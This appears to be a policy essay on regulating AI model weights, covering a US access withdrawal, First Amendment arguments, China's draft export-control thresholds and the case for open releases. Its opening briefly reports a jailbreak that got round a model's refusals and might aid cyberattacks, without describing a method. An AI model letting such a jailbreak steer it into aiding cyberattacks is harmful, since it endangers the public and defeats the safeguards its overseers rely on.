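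Access to Fable 5 was withdrawn after a report that a "jailbreak", a way round the model's refusals, might let people use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Access returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

A law that required a licence to publish weights would also face a free-speech challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after companies had spent years complying with it.

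The argument that weights are speech looks weaker than Daniel Bernstein's argument that his encryption program was speech, because programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading trillions of numbers. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in a 1965 case about a Maryland board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Officials must decide quickly, the government must go to court to block publication, and the court must rule promptly. The judges in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules lacked these protections. For AI weights, the government would also need clear criteria, such as a test of how much a fine-tuned model helps with a biological weapon. The June order to Anthropic, which concerned access and not publication, would be a bad example for such a system because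 the department sent it as an unpublished letter.

### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's rules may matter more than Washington's. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies need permission to export or may not export at all. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

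- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models above the parameter limit and none above the limit on operations. More will probably qualify soon. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

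China's proposed AI export controls are tiered. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A ministry spokesperson quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said that open-source projects could receive automatic licences once they registered. The strictest tier is a ban that would cover, among other things, certain AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

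If most open releases get automatic licences, the draft will work more like registration than licensing. It may still make companies more careful, and several Chinese developers have already reduced their models' hacking abilities. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it could cut off open models, though it isn't doing so now.

A company can easily avoid the parameter limit by designing a model with slightly under two trillion parameters. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final.

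A requirement to register certain exports, including licensing technology for use abroad, took effect immediately. The rest of China's new export controls were still only proposed on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk thinks the limits on leading models mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. The final rules may therefore not put the models most dangerous to the public in the strictest tier.

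### The case for leaving open releases alone

The June shutdown gave people outside the United States a strong reason to want models they can run themselves. French President Macron warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, the economies that build on its AI would suffer. Even many national AI projects depend on other countries' open models. Singapore's main language model, for example, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

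An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that shutting down open development in the United States would mostly send users to Chinese models. This risk is less of a concern if the government holds back only one model that no Chinese developer has matched.

Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user, which would destroy open access, and would do little to prevent domestic misuse. Both points seem right. A government worried about mass harm would do better to set conditions for publishing the most dangerous models anywhere than to check who downloads them.

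Some opposition to restrictions is economic. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* responds to Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argued that open weights discourage investment in better models. The essay argues that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the price, and that switching to free ones is ordinary competition. This is a reasonable answer to Ball, but it doesn't address mass harm, because the victims of an attack have no say in which model the attacker uses.

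The essay also recommends keeping a mixture of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Unlike access controls, defences protect people regardless of which model an attacker uses. A hospital that installs its security updates is safer from attacks whether they involve Chinese, American or stolen models.

But the developer who publishes the weights usually doesn't pay for those defences. *Beyond the Binary* recommends AI incident teams, biosecurity drills and better public information, mostly at public expense. Relying on defences, like delaying a release, makes more sense for software flaws than for biological weapons.

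Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Open-model developers would have to do most of that work before publication. A small developer might struggle to afford it, so a government could require the most expensive tests only for models near the frontier and let other developers publish freely.
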